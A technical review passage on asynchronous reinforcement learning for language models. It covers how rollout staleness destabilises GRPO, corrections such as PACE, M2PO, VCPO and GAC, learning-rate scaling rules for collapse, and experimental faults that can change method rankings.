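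Adding machines to a synchronous system barely raises its total speed, because each machine then generates fewer responses at once and spends most of its time reading from memory. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO adds another delay because it can't score a response until the rest of its group is complete.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that one policy update on six graphics processors (GPUs) took 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training. Lambert writes that asynchronous training also makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres, since the machines can exchange parameters less often.

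*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that saves some time by overlapping generation with training but stays strictly on-policy, so there is no lag. But a strictly on-policy system can't start the next batch until it finishes the current update, so one very slow response still holds everything up.

### One rollout's path through the pipeline

AReaL uses separate machines for generation and training. A controller sends prompts to the generators, a reward service scores each finished response, and the scored response goes into a buffer. The trainer updates the policy on batches from the buffer, using each rollout only once. After each update, the generators stop mid-response, load the new parameters and continue from the same token.

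Several policies can therefore write parts of one long response. Li and colleagues divide its average lag into two parts. If the response has T tokens, policy v_t wrote token t, policy c was current when the response was finished, and policy j is current when the trainer uses it, then

average lag = (1/T) Σ (c − v_t) + (j − c).

A response's average lag is the sum of its generation staleness, which builds up while the response is being written, and its waiting staleness, which builds up between its completion and its use in training. Suppose policies 100, 101, 102 and 103 each write 2,000 tokens of an 8,000-token response, which then waits in the buffer until the trainer has reached policy 107. Its generation staleness is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5 updates and its waiting staleness is 4, so its average lag is 5.5. A short response written entirely by policy 103 and used at the same time has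 a lag of 4.

Generation staleness depends on response length and the time between updates, while waiting staleness comes from a backlog. If the buffer always holds eight batches and the trainer takes one per update, a rollout waits eight updates on average. Faster generators would only add to the backlog. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a persistent backlog raised waiting staleness while generation staleness stayed fairly constant.

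Importance ratios are still meaningful when several versions of the policy each generate part of a response. Fu and colleagues prove that such a response is equivalent to one from a single policy that behaves like, say, version 100 for the early tokens and like later versions for the rest. The system only has to record each token's probability when it samples the token.

### What lag does to the gradient

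In theory, importance ratios correct for any amount of lag, but the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 5% in probability. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of about 1.6. If it is normally distributed, the weighted batch contains only about 8% as much information as the same number of unweighted responses. With changes of 10% per token, this falls to about 0.005%, and one or two responses dominate the update.

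Clipping each token's ratio separately, as PPO does, avoids this but discards part of the gradient. Zheng and colleagues found that at a lag of 256 updates, GRPO clipped only 1.22% of all tokens. However, in 90 million training tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios furthest from 1, which are the most likely to be clipped, tended to belong to tokens where the model was undecided between several continuations. The model can often learn most from these tokens.

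Zheng and colleagues then removed the clipping. Training on the same old rollouts at first worked better than with clipping, and sometimes as well as training on current rollouts, but it eventually collapsed. The old data evidently contained enough information to learn from, and the difficulty was controlling the variance when training on it.

In the experiments in *BAPO* (2025), more lag made the policy lose randomness faster and explore less. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the failure to the later parts of responses with negative advantages. This fits the earlier calculation in which negative rewards on old rollouts pushed the policy further from its previous behaviour.

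To measure how soon training collapses, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with plain GRPO and varied only the lag. Training on current rollouts remained stable. Accuracy collapsed after about 220 updates with a lag of 8, 150 with a lag of 16 and 130 with a lag of 32, and it did not recover.

### Limiting the lag

The simplest remedy is a cap. AReaL counts rollouts as it starts them. If B is the batch size and policy i is current, the controller starts rollout number N only when

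⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + K.

The left side is the number of the batch that the rollout would join if the trainer used rollouts in order, so K is the intended maximum lag. With B = 512 and K = 4, the controller can start a total of 7,680 rollouts before policy 10 has to be updated. A very long response may exceed the maximum lag if it misses its batch and joins a later one.

With K = 0, the system is synchronous again. A small K brings back much of the waiting, since generators have to pause while the trainer catches up. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a large K and a training objective that still works with old data.

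PACE, the method of Li and colleagues, limits the backlog by throwing rollouts away. If the buffer holds 300 finished rollouts and its target size is 100, PACE aims to reject two-thirds of them, with some smoothing over time. It rejects those with the highest

waiting staleness + F · generation staleness,

where F is between 0 and 1. To set F, PACE measures how much the probabilities of a response's earlier tokens have changed since an earlier policy wrote them. F is close to 0 when they have changed little compared with other recent responses.

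The reason for F is that harder problems often need longer responses, so a filter based only on age would discard many of them and leave the policy to train on easier problems. Li and colleagues found that the prompts with the lowest accuracy tended to have the oldest rollouts. With the age-only filter, the policy earned more reward late in training than under synchronous training but scored lower on the single-answer tests below, as one would expect if its training problems had become easier.

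The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics problems. In the second test, the model could also run code.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, single answer | Qwen3-4B, with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, age only | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

PACE added only about two seconds to each asynchronous update. The second column shows a large gain over unfiltered training, but the comparison isn't clean because PACE had four GPUs generating rollouts and the unfiltered system had two. PACE's 8.8-point lead over M2PO is better evidence because both used the same hardware. Each score is a method's best evaluation in the first 300 updates, so a drop in accuracy after that evaluation wouldn't appear.

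### Reweighting old tokens

Old rollouts cause a particular problem for PPO because it uses the policy that generated them both as the denominator of the importance ratio and as the centre of the range in which the new policy can move. When that policy is old, clipping keeps the new policy close to outdated behaviour.

AReaL's decoupled objective separates these roles. Let π_behav be the policy that generated the token and π_prox a recent policy. The trainer maximises the average of

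(π_prox/π_behav) · min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),  with u = π_θ/π_prox.

Suppose an old policy gave a token a probability of 10%, the current policy gives it 15%, and its advantage is positive. With ε = 0.2, ordinary PPO would not raise the probability further, because the ratio of the current probability to the old one is 1.5, above the limit of 1.2. The decoupled objective gives the token a weight of 1.5 and lets its probability rise to 18%. Fu and colleagues use the policy just before each training step as π_prox, so they have to recalculate the probability of every token in the batch.

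On mathematics and coding tasks, AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final accuracy. These results are for the whole system, including several engineering improvements, so they don't measure the effect of the objective alone.

The factor π_prox/π_behav can still become very large. Truncated importance sampling caps it, typically at 2. A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% then has a weight of 2 instead of 10. Unlike a clipped token, it still contributes to the gradient, though less than it would with an exact correction.

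M2PO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, limits the batch as a whole. Its measure of mismatch is the second moment of the log ratios,

M₂ = average of (log ρ)²,

where ρ is a token's importance ratio. The average covers only tokens that PPO might clip, which are those with a positive advantage and ρ > 1 or a negative advantage and ρ < 1. If M₂ exceeds 0.04, M2PO removes the token with the largest value and recalculates, repeating this until the average is low enough. Squaring prevents positive and negative log ratios from cancelling, as they can in an estimate of the KL divergence.

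For example, suppose 1,000 such tokens all have positive advantages, and 900 have a log ratio of 0.05, 95 have 0.3 and five have 3. PPO with ε = 0.2 would clip the last 100. M₂ is 0.056, and removing two of the five extreme tokens lowers it to 0.038, which is within the limit, so M2PO keeps the other 998. The three remaining extreme tokens have ratios of about 20. The limit preserves more of the data than clipping does, but it doesn't guarantee that every remaining weight is moderate.

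Zheng and colleagues tested M2PO on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using eight mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. They report that it performed as well as training on current rollouts even when every rollout was at least 256 updates old, and that it beat competing methods by up to 11.2% in average accuracy. M2PO removed only 0.06% of tokens.

VCPO, from *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), instead adjusts the learning rate according to the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the rollouts' weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one response in a batch of eight has a weight of 5 and the others have 0.5, the effective sample size is 2.7, and a full-sized update would rely heavily on that one response.

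VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards to reduce the variance. With exact importance weights, a constant baseline b doesn't change the average gradient, but it does change the noise. If w is a response's weight, g the gradient of its log-probability and r its reward, the noise in w(r − b)g is smallest when

b = E[w²‖g‖² r] / E[w²‖g‖²].

The best baseline therefore depends most on responses with large weights. GRPO uses the group's average reward, which counts every response equally and can be far from the best baseline when the weights are uneven.

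### Controlling the direction of updates

Xu and colleagues argue that corrections to the weights address only part of the problem. They measured the cosine of the angle between each update's gradient and the previous one, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine stayed near zero in synchronous training, but with old rollouts it moved away from zero and became erratic before training collapsed. At a lag of 16, it began to rise at about update 80, some 70 updates before the collapse.

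The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. The error in a gradient from old rollouts depends on how far the policy has moved since it generated them, and recent gradients determined that movement. If the error points in the same direction as the movement, the next update pushes the policy further that way, which makes the next error larger.

Gradient alignment control (GAC) breaks this loop by changing the gradient. It does not change the update when the cosine is small, and it skips the update when the cosine is very large. In between, it shrinks the part of the gradient that is parallel to the previous one. If that part has length 0.6 and the perpendicular part has length 0.8, the cosine is 0.6. With a target of 0.1, GAC reduces the parallel part to 0.1 and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the cosine falls to about 0.12.

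The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. All methods except the first trained on rollouts that were 16 updates old.

| Model | GRPO, synchronous | GRPO | M2PO | BAPO | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 49.3% | 53.7% |

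GAC recovered nearly all the accuracy that plain GRPO lost. It also kept the training reward stable at a lag of 32, where plain GRPO collapsed. But GAC shrinks or skips some updates, which resembles lowering the learning rate at those steps, and a lower learning rate might have stabilised plain GRPO as well.

### Lag and the learning rate

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested how the two interact. They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using plain GRPO and a constant learning rate. The generators loaded the latest policy once every S updates, so the lag rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. The table shows how many updates each run completed before it collapsed. The results were identical for both models.

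| Updates between refreshes, S | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S times the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Further runs at S = 32 narrowed the boundary to between 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling S, the time between refreshes, therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

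The optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate. After k updates, the policy can have moved a distance roughly proportional to k times the learning rate, and Song and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to this distance. The similar rule for stale opponents has a different cause, because the policy was cycling in that case. Here the reward is fixed, and old rollouts bias the gradient.

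Their proof bounds the error but doesn't show that it causes collapse. To argue that it does, they use a simplified model that assumes the error reinforces the policy's recent movement, much as Xu and colleagues suggest.

In the runs that failed, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of S. In the simplified model, an unstable policy drifts at a steady speed and fails after moving a certain distance. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone collapse without preventing it, and a long period of improvement doesn't prove that a run is stable. The extra runs at S = 32 were stronger evidence of stability because they stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, more than twice as long as this rule predicts an unstable run would last.

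The same experiments cast some doubt on the gradient cosine as a warning of collapse. In runs close to the stability boundary, the cosine stayed as low as in stable runs until shortly before the collapse, so a method like GAC might have little time to react.

The product rule also reduces the benefit of asynchronous training. If a team quadruples the lag and cuts the learning rate to a quarter, the policy may need about four times as many updates to learn the same amount. That could cancel the time saved by keeping the hardware busy.

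The evidence is too limited to treat these rules as general laws. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 gave the same collapse times. Those times are also coarse, because the team could detect a collapse only when the generators loaded a new policy. At S = 32, every recorded time therefore had to be a multiple of 32. Qwen3-8B followed the same timing rule at S = 16, but with a constant twice as large, and the team didn't test that model at other values of S.

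Xu and colleagues' results also fit the timing rule poorly. Their runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 differed only in lag but collapsed at different times. Song and colleagues' model allows for this when the policy's drift hasn't reached its maximum speed, but the rule can't then predict when a run will fail.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, October 2026) shows how easily faults in an experiment can change the ranking of methods. Pan had developed SAN, a method that reduces the weight of surprising tokens and doesn't need the probabilities from the old policy. SAN beat truncated importance sampling and PPO in the first experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pan then reviewed the code and logs line by line and found four faults.

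The first was in the PPO ratio. The training library, verl, can take a token's old probability from the generator's records or recalculate it with the current policy. Pan had used the second option with one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping never happened. AReaL also recalculates probabilities, but its extra factor still corrects for the old policy. With a refresh every 96 updates, the supposed PPO runs ended at 10% to 28% accuracy. Runs with truncated importance sampling, which used the recorded probabilities, ended at 76% to 79%, about the same as a variant of SAN.

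The second fault was a line in the launch script that overwrote the random seed for truncated importance sampling, so three runs that should have used different data orders all used the same one. With the correct seeds and a refresh every 64 updates, the average gap between SAN's family of methods and truncated importance sampling shrank to 0.9 percentage points.

The third fault had the largest effect. In a separate program that simulated a lag of 32 updates, the first 33 updates all trained on the same 48 responses. Truncated importance sampling later collapsed to a reward of zero. When Pan gave every update a new batch with the same lag, the method learned steadily and reached 67% to 68% accuracy. SAN reached 75% to 77%, so it kept some advantage in this setting. The fourth fault was that two variants of SAN used different formulas from those in the draft paper.

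This study covers one small model over 100 updates, and it doesn't show that other papers contain the same mistakes. Some papers avoid at least one of the mistakes. Li and colleagues calculated their ratios from the recorded probabilities in the single-answer test, and Zheng and colleagues used different data for each early update. Song and colleagues also used verl, so the source of the old probabilities matters for their results too.

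Pan's runs also show that the numbers in Song and colleagues' rules don't transfer to other settings. With a refresh every 64 updates and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the product of the two is 40 times the lowest value at which the Llama runs collapsed, and the timing rule for Llama would predict collapse after 16 updates. But uncorrected GRPO had 74% to 78% accuracy after 100 updates. Pan used another model, easier problems and a small KL penalty, and any of these could have changed where collapse begins. Song and colleagues recommend measuring this threshold again for each model and setup.

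Published results differ most clearly on M2PO. Zheng and colleagues found that it matched synchronous training at a lag of 256. Xu and colleagues found it 2 to 5 points behind at a lag of only 16, and Li and colleagues also found it behind. Each team reported the best asynchronous results for its own method. Different learning rates could explain part of the disagreement, because 256 small updates may change a policy less than 16 large ones. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each method and repeat every run with several seeds.

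Several teams independently found that large lags harm plain GRPO, so this conclusion is fairly safe. The rankings of the corrections are much less certain.

### Lag with preference rewards

AReaL, M2PO, GAC, PACE and the experiments of Song and Pan all used tasks with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics. None used human or AI preferences. The reward for a correct answer doesn't change as the policy changes, so these experiments measured the effect of old rollouts without any stale rewards.

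In *Asynchronous RLHF*, an earlier study that used a reward model, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined how much lag RLHF can tolerate. Of the several algorithms they compared, online DPO, which trains on newly generated and labelled pairs, was the least sensitive to old rollouts. Larger policies were also less sensitive. In a test on following instructions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B about 40% faster than a synchronous run with the same final performance. Their attempts to save more computation reduced performance.

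Online DPO may tolerate lag well because its loss doesn't require the pairs to come from the current policy. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the pairs cover enough different responses, the optimal policy is the same no matter which policy generated them. This property wouldn't necessarily help in a preference game. For example, INPO also learns from pairs, but old pairs would train its policy to beat an earlier opponent.

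None of these experiments tested lag in a preference game or with a reward model that was being refitted. In both cases, a score can become outdated while a rollout waits in the buffer. If a preference game used AReaL's pipeline, each response would be scored as soon as it was finished. In the 8,000-token example, the score would be four updates old when the trainer used it, and importance ratios for the response's own tokens wouldn't correct the score.

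The trainer could instead score each response just before using it by comparing it with the newest finished responses. That would remove the staleness from waiting, but the newest finished responses would include too many short ones, because long responses started at the same time would still be incomplete. The policy would then compete against a version of itself that is biased toward short responses.
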